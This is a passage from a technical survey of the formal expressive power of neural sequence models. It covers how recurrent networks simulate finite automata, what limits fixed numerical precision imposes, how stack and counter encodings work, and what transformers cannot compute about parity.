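| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, −1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (odd, 1) |

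To turn this into a recogniser, the output layer gives weight 1 to every unit whose state is accepting and subtracts ½. The result is ½ for strings in the language and −½ for all others, so the margin does not depend on the string's length.

### Proof by induction

The claim is that after $t$ symbols only the unit for $(q_t, \sigma_t)$ outputs 1, where $q_t$ is the automaton's state and $\sigma_t$ is the last symbol.

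Before any input, $h_0$ has a single 1, at the start state $q_0$ paired with an arbitrary symbol. Suppose that after $t-1$ symbols the only 1 is at $(q_{t-1}, s)$ for some symbol $s$. Then $W h_{t-1}$ is the column of $W$ for that unit, which has a 1 at $(q', \sigma')$ exactly when $\delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma') = q'$. The vector $U x_t$ has a 1 at $(q', \sigma')$ exactly when $\sigma' = \sigma_t$. Both conditions hold only if $\sigma' = \sigma_t$ and $q' = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t) = q_t$. A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state, so only the unit for $(q_t, \sigma_t)$ passes the threshold. By induction, the claim holds for every input length.

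The old symbol $s$ does not affect the step, because all columns for the same state are equal. The choice of symbol in $h_0$ is therefore arbitrary.

### Why addition is not enough

Each unit computes a logical "and" of two facts, one about the state and one about the symbol. Addition alone can't do this. Suppose that the update $h_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b$, with no threshold, tracked parity using one fixed vector $e$ for *even* and another, $o$, for *odd*. If $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the columns of $U$ for the two symbols, the four transitions require

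$$We + u_0 + b = e, \quad Wo + u_1 + b = e, \quad We + u_1 + b = o, \quad Wo + u_0 + b = o.$$

The first two left-hand sides have the same sum as the last two, so $2e = 2o$ and the two states share one vector. Adding up all the 1s avoids this contradiction only by using a new vector for every count.

The network keeps the last symbol because one threshold unit per state isn't always enough, as a similar sum shows. The unit for *odd* would need a positive total for (odd, 0) and (even, 1), but not for (even, 0) and (odd, 1). This is impossible because the first two totals add up to the same number as the last two. With a separate unit for each pair of state and symbol, each unit has only one "and" to compute.

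Svete and Cotterell point out that ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged, can replace the threshold. The only totals that occur are −1, 0 and 1, and both functions give the same outputs for these.

### Second-order networks

A second-order network multiplies the state by the symbol instead of adding their contributions:

$$h_{t,i} = \varphi\Big(\sum_{j,k} W_{ijk}\, h_{t-1,j}\, x_{t,k} + b_i\Big).$$

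The weights now form a three-dimensional array. Since $x_t$ is one-hot, the current symbol selects one matrix from this array, which we can write $T_\sigma$. To copy an automaton, the network uses one unit per state and sets the entry of $T_\sigma$ from state $q$ to state $q'$ to 1 if $\delta(q, \sigma) = q'$. For parity the matrices are

$$T_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0\\0&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1\\1&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

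Reading a 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and reading a 1 swaps its two entries. The product of two bits equals their logical "and", so this network needs no threshold and $\varphi$ can be the identity. The matrices also reproduce the transition monoid, because multiplying the matrices for a string's symbols gives the matrix for the whole string's effect.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting First and Second Order Recurrent Networks with Deterministic Finite Automata*, compare how closely the two kinds of network, without non-linearities, can match the automaton's update $T_\sigma h$ over a whole cube of vectors $h$. A second-order network reaches zero error by using the matrices $T_\sigma$ themselves. The Elman network here has only one matrix for all symbols, plus a shift for each symbol. For parity, that matrix would have to act as both the identity and the exchange. Recent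 linear recurrences return to matrices that depend on the input, but restrict their form to save computation.

The drawback of second-order networks is the number of weights. With $D$ units and $m$ symbols, the array has $mD^2$ entries, while the two matrices of an Elman network have $D^2 + mD$ in total. Mali, Kifer and colleagues (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy*, acknowledge that the array is hard to scale up and to train.

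On small problems, however, their second-order networks trained well. On the Tomita languages, seven simple regular languages that serve as a standard test, the second-order networks trained on strings of up to 50 symbols and then correctly classified 98.5% to 100% of test strings of up to 400 symbols. LSTMs scored 60% to 80%, and transformers 0% to 50%.

The comparison deserves some caution because the transformer scores are hard to interpret. The test set mixed strings inside and outside each language, so a network that always gave the same answer would score above 0%. The LSTM scores are also far below what others have obtained on similar tasks. For example, Butoi and colleagues' best LSTM had a perfect score on parity up to length 500. Mali and colleagues describe second-order networks as more powerful than ordinary recurrent networks on regular languages, but Minsky's construction shows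 that suitable weights exist for both, so any advantage must come from size or training.

### Keeping the states apart with smooth units

Trained networks normally use smooth functions such as the sigmoid

$$h_H(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-Hx}},$$

where the number $H$ sets the steepness. A sigmoid never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so every step introduces a small error. If these errors built up, the states would eventually blur together on long strings. Christian Omlin and C. Lee Giles showed in 1996 that a second-order network can avoid this. As Mali and colleagues summarise the result, the sigmoid can have two stable fixed points between 0 and 1, values to which a unit returns after a small disturbance.

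In the second-order network for parity, for example, each unit receives the value of exactly one unit from the previous step. If the bias is −½, a value $x$ becomes $h_H(x - \tfrac12)$. With $H = 6$, repeating this map drives every value above ½ towards about 0.93 and every value below ½ towards about 0.07. With $H = 3$, the curve is too flat to keep the values apart. The map's only fixed point is ½, and the gap between the two units shrinks by at least a quarter at each step, to less than a millionth after 50 symbols. The behaviour changes at $H = 4$, where the slope of the curve at its midpoint is exactly 1.

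*Provably Stable Interpretable Encodings of Context Free Grammars in RNNs* (Stogin, Mali and Giles, 2020) proves stability for automata with an added stack memory. Without the stack, the argument covers any DFA and takes only a few lines. Let the update be $h_t = h_H(T_\sigma h_{t-1} - \tfrac12)$, with $h_H$ applied to each entry, and suppose that every entry of $h_{t-1}$ is within $\varepsilon = 1/(4|Q|)$ of its ideal value of 0 or 1.

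1. A row of $T_\sigma$ contains at most $|Q|$ ones, so each entry of $T_\sigma h_{t-1}$ is within $|Q|\varepsilon = \tfrac14$ of its ideal value.
2. After subtracting ½, each entry is on the correct side of zero and at least ¼ away from it.
3. The sigmoid's output is then within $1/(1 + e^{H/4})$ of the ideal value. If $H \geq 4\ln(4|Q|)$, this is less than $\varepsilon$.

So the error after the step is again below $\varepsilon$. Since the network starts with no error, by induction the error stays below $\varepsilon$ at every step, and one fixed steepness is enough for strings of every length.

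Stogin and colleagues add that the weights only need to be close to the ideal ones, so the suitable weights for a sigmoid network fill a region of positive volume. By contrast, the weights with which a transformer computes parity on long inputs occupy a region of zero volume.

The same argument works for Minsky's first-order network if the bias is changed from −1 to −1.5. With a bias of −1, a unit for which only one of the two conditions holds has a total of exactly 0, which a sigmoid maps to ½. This helps to explain why Svete and Cotterell consider the construction harder to carry over to sigmoid and tanh than to ReLU. With a bias of −1.5, the total is ½ when both conditions hold, −½ when one does and −1.5 when neither does. This leaves a gap on both sides of zero, so a steep sigmoid can keep the states apart. Tanh is a sigmoid stretched to run from −1 to 1, so rescaling the weights and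 biases gives a tanh network.

The required steepness of the sigmoid depends on the automaton. The bound above grows with $|Q|$ because, in the worst case, a symbol sends every state to the same next state, whose unit then accumulates the errors of all the other units. In a companion paper, *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) found extreme automata for which the necessary weight strength grows with the number of states, although this was not typical of the automata they generated.

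Training can produce the same kind of stability. Manolios and Fanelli (1994), in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, observed that first-order networks can become true finite automata if trained for long enough, because their states settle around attractors. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, added a little noise to the activation function during training. This pushed the units towards their extreme values, and the networks' states formed separate clusters with deterministic transitions between them. When the researchers disturbed a state at random, the network returned to the original clusters. These clusters need not look like Minsky's one-hot vectors. Svete and Cotterell think it unlikely that trained language models would learn Minsky's mechanism, since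 such models tend to spread information across many units.

### Gates in LSTMs and GRUs

An LSTM keeps a second vector, the cell $c_t$, and updates it by

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ are sigmoids of the previous state and the current symbol, so their entries lie between 0 and 1. The candidate $g_t$ is an ordinary Elman update with tanh.

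Large constants in the gates can hold $f_t$ close to 0 and the other two gates close to 1. The cell then contains little more than $g_t$, and the LSTM becomes an Elman network with an extra tanh, which shrinks values near ±1 to about ±0.76. Larger weights can offset this shrinkage. A GRU's new state is $(1 - z_t) \odot g_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}$, so with $z_t$ near 0 and its other gate near 1, it is almost exactly an Elman network. Because the gates never quite reach 0 or 1, each step adds a small error, which the stability argument covers. Both architectures can therefore simulate every DFA.

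Gates can also carry out a transition more directly, because they multiply the old state by a number that depends on the symbol. An LSTM needs only one cell to store the last value written. On "ignore" it sets $f = 1$ and $i = 0$, which leaves the cell unchanged. On a write it sets $f = 0$ and $i = 1$, and the candidate supplies the new value, 1 or −1. The close match between the gates and the task may be one reason why LSTMs learned the flip-flop task so reliably in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

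Holding a value this way is less robust than restoring it at every step. A forget gate of 0.999 reduces the stored value to 37% of its original size after 1,000 "ignore" symbols, and the cell's update does not restore it. A gate can avoid this decay if its sigmoid output is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1.

### Every network with fixed precision is a finite automaton

The converse is easier to prove. Suppose a recurrent network has a state of $D$ values with $k$ bits each, and that $k$ does not depend on the length of the input. Each value can take at most $2^k$ forms, so the network has at most $2^{kD}$ possible state vectors. We can build a DFA from them:

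- The states are the possible vectors, and the start state is $h_0$.
- The transition function sends a vector $h$ and a symbol $\sigma$ to the vector that the network computes from them, including any rounding.
- A vector is an accepting state if the network's output layer accepts it.

The DFA and the network start at the same vector, and if they agree after $t-1$ symbols, they also agree after $t$, because both apply the same function to the same vector and symbol. They therefore accept the same strings. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) states the result in this form. It holds for Elman networks, LSTMs, GRUs, linear recurrences and any other update determined by the current vector and symbol. It does not apply directly to a transformer, whose store of keys and values grows with the input.

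Most of these automata are far too large to write down. A modest network with 100 values of 16 bits each has up to $2^{1600}$ states, or about $10^{481}$. Cotterell and colleagues suggest viewing a recurrent network as a compact description of such an automaton, with one set of weights defining all of its transitions. But a network may use far fewer states than this bound allows. Minsky's network for parity has four one-bit values, so 16 vectors are possible, but only four occur. Merging those with the same parity leaves the two states of the original automaton.

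Together, the two directions show that recurrent networks with a fixed number of bits per value recognise exactly the regular languages. The first direction needs only a suitable update, such as Minsky's, whose units store one bit each. The sigmoid and tanh versions also work if each value has enough bits, because they can tolerate the small additional error from rounding.

The result covers the hardest running example, swaps of five objects. With 120 arrangements and ten symbols, Minsky's construction uses 1,200 units and the second-order one uses 120. Both networks track the objects through a sequence of swaps of any length. Other constructions need fewer units, and networks whose values may have an unlimited number of bits can recognise more than regular languages and can even compute everything that a general-purpose computer can.

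### Recurrent language models as probabilistic automata

A language model has to assign probabilities as well as track the state. The corresponding machine is a probabilistic finite-state automaton, which gives each transition a probability and each state a probability of stopping. For every state, the stopping probability and the probabilities of the outgoing transitions add up to 1. The automaton is deterministic if it has a single start state and each symbol leads from a given state to at most one next state.

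Svete and Cotterell keep Minsky's $W$, $U$ and $b$ and add an output matrix $E$. The column of $E$ for unit $(q, \sigma)$ lists the logarithms of the probabilities, in state $q$, of each possible next symbol and of stopping. Because $h_t$ has a single 1, $E h_t$ equals the corresponding column of $E$. The softmax function, which exponentiates its inputs and divides by their sum, then turns the logarithms back into probabilities.

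For example, suppose a model should generate only strings with an even number of 1s. In state *even* it could produce 0 or 1 with probability 0.4 each and stop with probability 0.2. In state *odd* it could produce 0 or 1 with probability 0.5 each and never stop. The string 11 then has probability $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, and the string 1 has probability 0. A probability of 0 requires an entry of $-\infty$ in $E$, because softmax gives every finite input a positive probability. Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, can output exact zeros and leaves a list of probabilities unchanged, so $E$ can contain the probabilities themselves.

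A threshold network with $D$ units can also be converted into an automaton. Each of the network's $2^D$ possible vectors becomes a state, and its next-symbol probabilities at that vector become the probabilities of the transitions out of that state. Threshold Elman language models are therefore equivalent to deterministic probabilistic automata.

Non-deterministic probabilistic automata are strictly more expressive. This differs from ordinary recognition, where every non-deterministic automaton has an equivalent DFA. Svete and Cotterell give an example that generates strings of the form $ab^nc$. After the $a$, the machine moves to one of two states with equal probability. The first produces another $b$ with probability 0.9 and ends with $c$ with probability 0.1, and the second does the reverse. The probability of the whole string is

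$$0.05 \times 0.9^n + 0.45 \times 0.1^n.$$

The more $b$'s appear, the more likely the machine is to be in the first state. The probability that the next symbol is $c$ is 0.5 after no $b$'s, 0.18 after one and about 0.11 after two, and it keeps falling towards 0.1 without reaching it. A deterministic automaton has only one next-symbol distribution per state, so it would need infinitely many states to match these probabilities.

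A recurrent network can handle this case if it stores a probability for each state of the automaton instead of a single current state. In *Lower Bounds on the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Language Models*, Svete, Nowak and colleagues (2024) prove that an Elman network with ReLU units can do this for any probabilistic finite-state automaton. If $\sigma$ was the last symbol, unit $(q, \sigma)$ holds the probability that the automaton has generated the string so far and is now in state $q$. Otherwise the unit holds 0. A bias of −1 can again select the right units. When the input symbol matches the unit's $\sigma$, the input matrix adds 1, which cancels the bias, and the probability passes through unchanged. When it does not match, the total is a probability minus 1, which ReLU turns into 0.

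Each step multiplies the stored probabilities by fractions, so the number of bits needed to store them can grow in proportion to the length of the string. With that much precision, the network can reproduce the automaton's distribution exactly, using either sparsemax or a softmax that accepts $-\infty$.

With an ordinary softmax and a small feed-forward network at the output, the recurrent network can approximate the target distribution as closely as desired. Svete and colleagues measure closeness by total variation distance, which is half the sum, over all strings, of the absolute differences between the probabilities the two assign. Small errors at each symbol can multiply over a long string, but very long strings have so little total probability that they barely affect this distance. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't establish whether training would find them.

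## How numerical precision changes what a recurrent network can recognise

Researchers have described recurrent networks both as Turing-complete and as no stronger than finite automata, and both descriptions are correct under different assumptions about numerical precision. A Turing machine is a finite automaton with an unlimited tape that it can read and write, and a system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. A recurrent network has no tape, so to simulate a Turing machine it has to store the tape's contents in its state. This works only if the numbers in the state can have as many digits as the computation needs.

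### Storing a stack in one number

Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, built a Turing-complete network from units with the activation function

$$\sigma(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x < 0 \\ x & \text{if } 0 \le x \le 1 \\ 1 & \text{if } x > 1. \end{cases}$$

Minsky's threshold units output only 0 or 1, so a network of them has finitely many states. The sloping part of $\sigma$ lets a unit hold any fraction between 0 and 1, with any number of digits.

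The network represents the tape as two stacks. A stack is a list that a machine can read and change only at the top. One stack holds the tape to the left of the machine's current position and the other holds the rest, so moving along the tape means taking a symbol off one stack (a pop) and putting one on the other (a push). If a stack contains the bits $a_1 a_2 \cdots a_k$, with $a_1$ at the top, one unit stores it as

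$$q = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2a_i + 1}{4^i}.$$

In base 4, this writes each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. An empty stack is the number 0. The stack operations then need only multiplication by constants, addition and $\sigma$:

| Operation | Formula |
|---|---|
| push the bit $a$ | $q/4 + a/2 + 1/4$ |
| pop the top bit $a$ | $4q - 2a - 1$ |
| read the top bit | $\sigma(4q - 2)$ |
| check that the stack is not empty | $\sigma(4q)$ |

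Suppose the stack holds a 1 on top of a 0. Its number is $3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16$. Pushing a 0 gives $13/64 + 1/4 = 29/64$, which is 0.131 in base 4. To read the top, the network computes $\sigma(4 \cdot 29/64 - 2) = \sigma(-3/16) = 0$, and popping that 0 gives $4 \cdot 29/64 - 1 = 13/16$ again.

The unused digits 0 and 2 leave gaps between the possible values. A stack with 0 on top has a number below ½, and a stack with 1 on top has a number of at least ¾, so a single unit can tell them apart. In ordinary binary, 0.0111…1 and 0.1 start with different digits but can be as close together as we like, so no unit with fixed weights can separate them in every case.

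The network also has to choose an operation without multiplying two of its own values. Siegelmann and Sontag do this with large negative inputs that switch units off. If a control bit $c$ is 1 when the network should pop and 0 when it should leave the stack alone, the update is

$$\sigma\big(\sigma(4q - 2a + 3c - 4) + \sigma(q - c)\big).$$

When $c = 1$, the first inner term is the popped stack and the second is 0. When $c = 0$, the first is 0 and the second is $q$.

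The full network takes four steps for each step of the Turing machine. Siegelmann and Sontag estimate that 1,058 units are enough for a universal machine, which can run any program supplied as input. All weights are fractions. If weights could be arbitrary real numbers, the network could compute functions that no computer can, because one weight with infinitely many digits could contain the answers for every possible input.

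### Bits needed by the stack

Each symbol on the stack takes one base-4 digit, or two bits. A stack that starts with $n$ symbols holds at most $n + t$ after $t$ machine steps, so the number encoding it needs up to $2(n + t)$ bits. A more efficient encoding could at best halve this, since each of the $2^k$ different stacks of $k$ bits needs its own value.

Ordinary number formats can store only a short stack. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, enough for 12 symbols. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, give a rougher estimate of about 15. Beyond the limit, each push rounds away information at the bottom of the stack. Bates (2026), in *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, implemented the construction. One version uses base 40 and 64-bit numbers, and every pop multiplies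 the rounding error by 40, so only nine pops are reliable. That is enough to check whether a string of eight brackets is balanced.

Siegelmann and Sontag's network can also run for any number of steps after the input ends, whereas recurrent networks in practice make one update per symbol. But its precision is what lets it recognise non-regular languages. With a fixed number of bits, extra steps only move the network among the same finite set of states. Samuel Korsky and Robert Berwick proved in *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) that one-layer ReLU networks with unlimited precision are at least as powerful as pushdown automata, which are finite automata with a stack.

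### Counting in LSTMs and ReLU networks

A counter needs far fewer bits than a stack. To recognise strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, with $n \ge 1$, a machine can add 1 for each a, subtract 1 for each b, and accept if the count ends at 0. A small automaton also checks that no a comes after a b. For a string of 64,000 symbols, the count fits in about 16 bits, while a stack holding the whole string would take 128,000.

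Weiss and colleagues showed that an LSTM can count in a single cell. It sets the forget and input gates to 1, and the candidate value to 1 for an a and −1 for a b, so the update becomes $c_t = c_{t-1} \pm 1$. The cell's value is unbounded, so the count can keep growing. The output $\tanh(c_t)$ is 0 when the count is 0 and at least 0.76 in absolute value for every other whole number, so a count of 0 is easy to distinguish from the rest.

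In a GRU, the new state $(1 - z_t) \odot g_t + z_t \odot h_{t-1}$ is a weighted average of numbers between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. To keep all of the old value, the GRU must set $z_t = 1$, which leaves no weight for the new value $g_t$. An Elman network with tanh has the same limited range. It could count in small steps, such as 0.001, but tanh distorts the total as it grows, and longer strings need smaller steps. An Elman network with ReLU instead of tanh can count. It uses one unit for the a's and another for the b's, because a ReLU unit can't store a negative number, and the output layer compares the two.

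A tanh network might instead spread the count over several units as binary digits, positive for 1 and negative for 0. Weiss and colleagues prove that this fails for three or more digits if one symbol raises the count and another lowers it. With three digits, counting up from 1 (001) gives 010 and counting down gives 000, so the "up" symbol must push the middle digit higher than the "down" symbol does. Counting up from 3 (011) gives 100 and counting down gives 010, so the "up" symbol must now push the middle digit lower than the "down" symbol does. An Elman network adds the same vector for a given symbol whatever the state, so it can't do both. The proof rules out only this encoding. Minsky's one-hot units can count up to any fixed limit, although the number of units grows with the limit.

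Weiss and colleagues found that the LSTM and the GRU behaved differently on counting tasks, although Cotterell and colleagues point out that many people regard the GRU as an equivalent of the LSTM that needs less computation. Weiss and colleagues trained networks with ten units on strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM remained correct up to $n = 256$, and plots of its cells showed clear counters. After that it began to accept one b too many, because its gates were not quite at 0 or 1 and each step added a slightly wrong amount. The GRU made the same mistake from $n = 39$, well within its training range. On a test set of near misses and correct strings with $n$ up to about 200, the LSTM scored 100% and the GRU 87%.

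### Saturated networks

*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) proposed a general way to exclude encodings like Siegelmann and Sontag's, by multiplying all of a network's parameters by a number $N$ and letting $N$ grow without limit. Every sigmoid then becomes a switch between 0 and 1, and every tanh a switch between −1 and 1. Later work calls the result a saturated network. Merrill also requires the network to update exactly once per input symbol.

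Saturation makes it possible to count the states a network can reach:

- An Elman network with $k$ tanh units has at most $2^k$ states, because each unit is either −1 or 1.
- Each unit of a GRU either keeps its old value or takes a new one of −1 or 1. Since it starts at 0, a GRU with $k$ units has at most $3^k$ states.
- Each LSTM cell either keeps or erases its old value and then adds −1, 0 or 1. After $n$ symbols it can hold any whole number from $-n$ to $n$, so $k$ cells have up to $(2n+1)^k$ combinations.

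Saturated Elman networks and GRUs recognise exactly the regular languages, while saturated LSTMs recognise more. But saturated LSTMs can't recognise the language of all strings of the form $w\#w^R$, where $w^R$ is $w$ written backwards. After 100 symbols, an LSTM with ten cells has about $10^{23}$ possible combinations of counts, and the output gates multiply this by at most about a thousand. There are about $10^{30}$ binary strings of that length, so two different strings must leave the network in the same state, and it will then treat them identically whatever follows.

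Trained networks sometimes exceed these limits. Merrill trained language models with only two hidden units on strings of $n$ a's, $n$ b's and a final c, with $n$ up to 1,000, and tested them with $n$ between 2,000 and 2,200. The Elman network, the GRU and the LSTM all scored at least 99.9%. The Elman network and the GRU must have stored the count in small differences between values from −1 to 1. When Merrill added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the state, the Elman network's accuracy fell to 50% and the GRU's to 54%, while the LSTM's stayed at 99.9%. Saturation seems to be a better predictor of which solutions withstand noise than of which ones training can find. Merrill suggests that the networks did better than those of Weiss and colleagues because networks learn more easily from predicting every next symbol than from a single yes-or-no label.

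### A hierarchy of recurrent networks

Two networks that can both count can differ in whether they can react to the count. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, describe this difference using weighted finite automata. Such an automaton gives every transition a numerical weight, multiplies the weights along each path that reads the string, and adds up the products. An architecture is rationally recurrent if weighted automata can compute everything its state can compute.

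| Saturated network | Bits of memory for $n$ symbols | Rationally recurrent? |
|---|---|---|
| Elman with tanh, GRU | constant | yes |
| QRNN | proportional to $\log n$ | yes |
| LSTM | proportional to $\log n$ | no |

The QRNN is a simplified LSTM whose gates depend only on the last few input symbols. It can add to and subtract from a count, but its gates cannot depend on that count. An LSTM's gates also receive the previous output, so the network can, for example, stop subtracting when the count reaches 0, and so compute $\max(i - j, 0)$ on $i$ a's followed by $j$ b's.

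No weighted automaton can compute this function. For any function that a weighted automaton computes, consider the infinite table with a row for each beginning of a string and a column for each continuation. A finite number of rows must be enough to produce all the others by scaling and adding. For the plain difference $i - j$, two rows suffice. For $\max(i - j, 0)$, part of the table looks like this:

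| Beginning ↓, continuation → | (nothing) | b | bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **a** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **aa** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **aaa** | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Each extra a gives a row with a non-zero entry in a column where all earlier rows have 0, so no finite number of rows is enough.

A more powerful output layer can make up for some of the difference between a QRNN and an LSTM. To recognise $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, an LSTM needs one output layer and a QRNN needs two. But Merrill and colleagues construct a language that an LSTM can recognise and a QRNN cannot, whatever its output layer. *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata* (2020) explains that LSTMs can also compare a count with numbers other than 0, for example to check whether it is at most 5.

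### Fixed precision and the rules of arithmetic

Weiss and colleagues describe their networks as having finite precision, but a counter that grows forever needs more and more bits. In 32-bit floating point, even a perfect LSTM counter gets stuck at $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, because $2^{24} + 1$ has no exact representation and rounds back to $2^{24}$. The network then accepts any longer run of a's followed by exactly 16,777,216 b's. With a fixed number of bits per value, the network has finitely many states, so it can recognise only regular languages.

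Which regular languages remain depends on more than the number of bits. Nowak and colleagues argue that a theorem about a network must specify four things: the set of values that numbers can take, how results are rounded to that set, what happens on overflow, and the order in which the computer evaluates an expression. They compare several kinds of arithmetic:

| Arithmetic | When a result is too large | Bits per value | Can regrouping a sum change the result? |
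|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | does not occur | can grow with the input | no |
| Floating point | becomes infinity | fixed | yes |
| Signed integers with clamping | stays at the largest value | fixed | yes |
| Unsigned integers with wrap-around | starts again from 0 | fixed | no |

Overflow can add abilities that a network's formula does not suggest. Wrap-around turns repeated addition of 1 into a modular counter. Clamping can even supply a missing non-linearity. If a computer clamps every result to the range from −127 to 127, a network can compute ReLU by subtracting 127 from a value and then adding it back. The value 5 becomes −122 and then 5 again, but −5 is clamped to −127 instead of reaching −132, and then becomes 0. Nowak and colleagues use this to build a recurrence whose formula looks linear but which can simulate any DFA. This construction doesn't refute the known limits on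 linear recurrences, because those limits apply only to updates that are still linear when a computer carries them out.

Nowak and colleagues also object to the common practice of proving a theorem for real numbers and treating rounding as a small error, since errors can add up without limit over long strings. This objection does not apply to the steep sigmoid networks of the previous section, because each step pulls the state back towards its ideal value and keeps small rounding errors from accumulating.

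### Evaluation order and parallel computation

Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In 32-bit floating point,

$$(1 + 2^{24}) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad 1 + (2^{24} - 2^{24}) = 1.$$

In the first sum, the 1 disappears when the computer adds it to $2^{24}$. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the 1 is added.

This matters for linear recurrences because hardware usually speeds them up by combining neighbouring steps in parallel. The grouping makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but with rounding it can change the result. For example, a state that adds up the inputs $2^{24}$, 1, 1 and $-2^{24}$ should end at 2. Adding them in order loses both 1s to rounding and gives 0. Adding them in pairs first gives $2^{24}$ and $-2^{24} + 1$, which sum to 1. A network that accepts whenever the total is positive therefore rejects the string when run step by step and accepts it when run in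 parallel, with the same weights.

Nowak and colleagues require a fixed order of operations within each update, and each update must finish before the next begins. The proof that a fixed-precision network is a finite automaton depends on the second condition, because the computer must calculate each state from the previous state and one symbol. Some compilers and hardware may change the order of operations between runs, and the weights then no longer determine a single function.

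Nowak and colleagues report no measurements of how often this changes the answers of trained networks. The order of operations makes no difference if every intermediate result is exact. For example, the matrices that track swaps of objects and their products contain only 0s and 1s, so a computer can multiply them in any grouping without error.

### The objection that real computers have finite memory

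Every physical computer has finite memory, so any network running on one is a finite automaton. One could conclude that theorems about unlimited or growing precision are irrelevant to real networks, though by the same reasoning a laptop is a finite automaton too. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise of finite memory and studies networks that can call external tools.

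How fast a task's memory needs grow with input length matters even when that length is limited. To recognise $w\#w^R$ for binary strings $w$ of length $m$, a machine that reads from left to right needs at least $2^m$ states, or $m$ bits of memory. A network with 100 values of 16 bits has only 1,600 bits, so no amount of training will let it do this when $w$ has 1,601 bits. Counting to $m$ is also a finite task when length is limited, but it takes only about $\log_2 m$ bits, so the same network has ample memory to count the symbols in any string we could feed it.

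Zubić and colleagues prove that a fixed-precision recurrent model becomes Turing-complete if it can read, write and move along an unlimited external tape. A tool with finitely many states, commands and replies does not have this effect, because a larger finite automaton can simulate the model and the tool together. A physical tape is also finite, but we can extend it without changing the network.

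Limited precision is a stronger objection when Siegelmann and Sontag's theorem is used as evidence about trained networks. Their encoding fits only a dozen symbols into a 32-bit number, and Weiss and colleagues think training is unlikely to find such delicate constructions. The objection does not apply to regular languages, because Minsky's construction needs only one bit per unit.

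## Transformers with a fixed number of bits

A recurrent network with a fixed number of bits per value can recognise every regular language, but transformers under the same restriction recognise far fewer. The number they recognise depends on how attention selects positions, how the computer rounds, and what information about positions the network receives. In all the settings below, transformers cannot recognise parity at any depth or width, and this limit doesn't depend on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1.

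### Hahn's limit on parity

Hahn (2019) gave the first proof of such a limit in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. The proof covers hard attention, where a head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position instead of averaging over many. Hahn proved that for any hard-attention transformer, we can fix a small share of the input symbols, say 10%, so that the output depends on at most $c$ of the others, where $c$ does not grow with the length of the string.

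The proof fixes the symbols that receive the highest attention scores from many heads, so those heads attend to them whatever the other symbols are. Each vector in the first layer then depends on only a few free symbols. After this step is repeated for each layer, the output depends on a bounded number of free symbols. A long string therefore has a free symbol that has no effect on the output, even though flipping it changes the parity. The method does not apply to a language such as "no 0s", because fixing a single 0 decides membership. One head that attends to a 0 whenever the string contains one is enough to recognise this language.

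Hahn proved a weaker result for ordinary soft attention. Changing one symbol in a string of length $n$ changes the final vector by at most a constant times $1/n$. On long strings, a transformer's predictions for the next symbol are therefore nearly the same after an odd number of 1s as after an even number, and its loss approaches that of a guess from overall symbol frequencies. This limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy, since a tiny difference can still put the output on the correct side of the decision boundary. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, used layer normalisation to bring the loss of their transformer for parity as close to zero as desired. Hahn also explained that stronger limits on soft attention would be hard to prove, because showing that it cannot evaluate Boolean formulas would separate TC0 from NC1.

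Chiang and Cholak's network gives each position $i$ the value $i/n$, which no fixed number of bits can represent for every $n$. Later theorems describe exactly which languages transformers can recognise with a fixed number of bits.

### Unique hard attention and the star-free languages

In *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023), Yang, Chiang and Angluin study hard attention with strict masking, where position $i$ can attend only to positions before $i$. The network has no position encodings (vectors that encode each symbol's position), so only the mask provides information about order. If several positions tie for the highest score, a fixed rule picks the leftmost or the rightmost.

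Hard attention produces only finitely many values, even with exact real arithmetic. Suppose the vectors entering a layer take at most $V$ different values. Each output depends on a position's own vector and at most one other, so there are at most $V(V+1)$ possible outputs. With a finite alphabet and a fixed number of layers, the network can therefore produce only finitely many vectors. Yang and colleagues show that linear temporal logic can describe where each vector occurs, so the network recognises only star-free languages.

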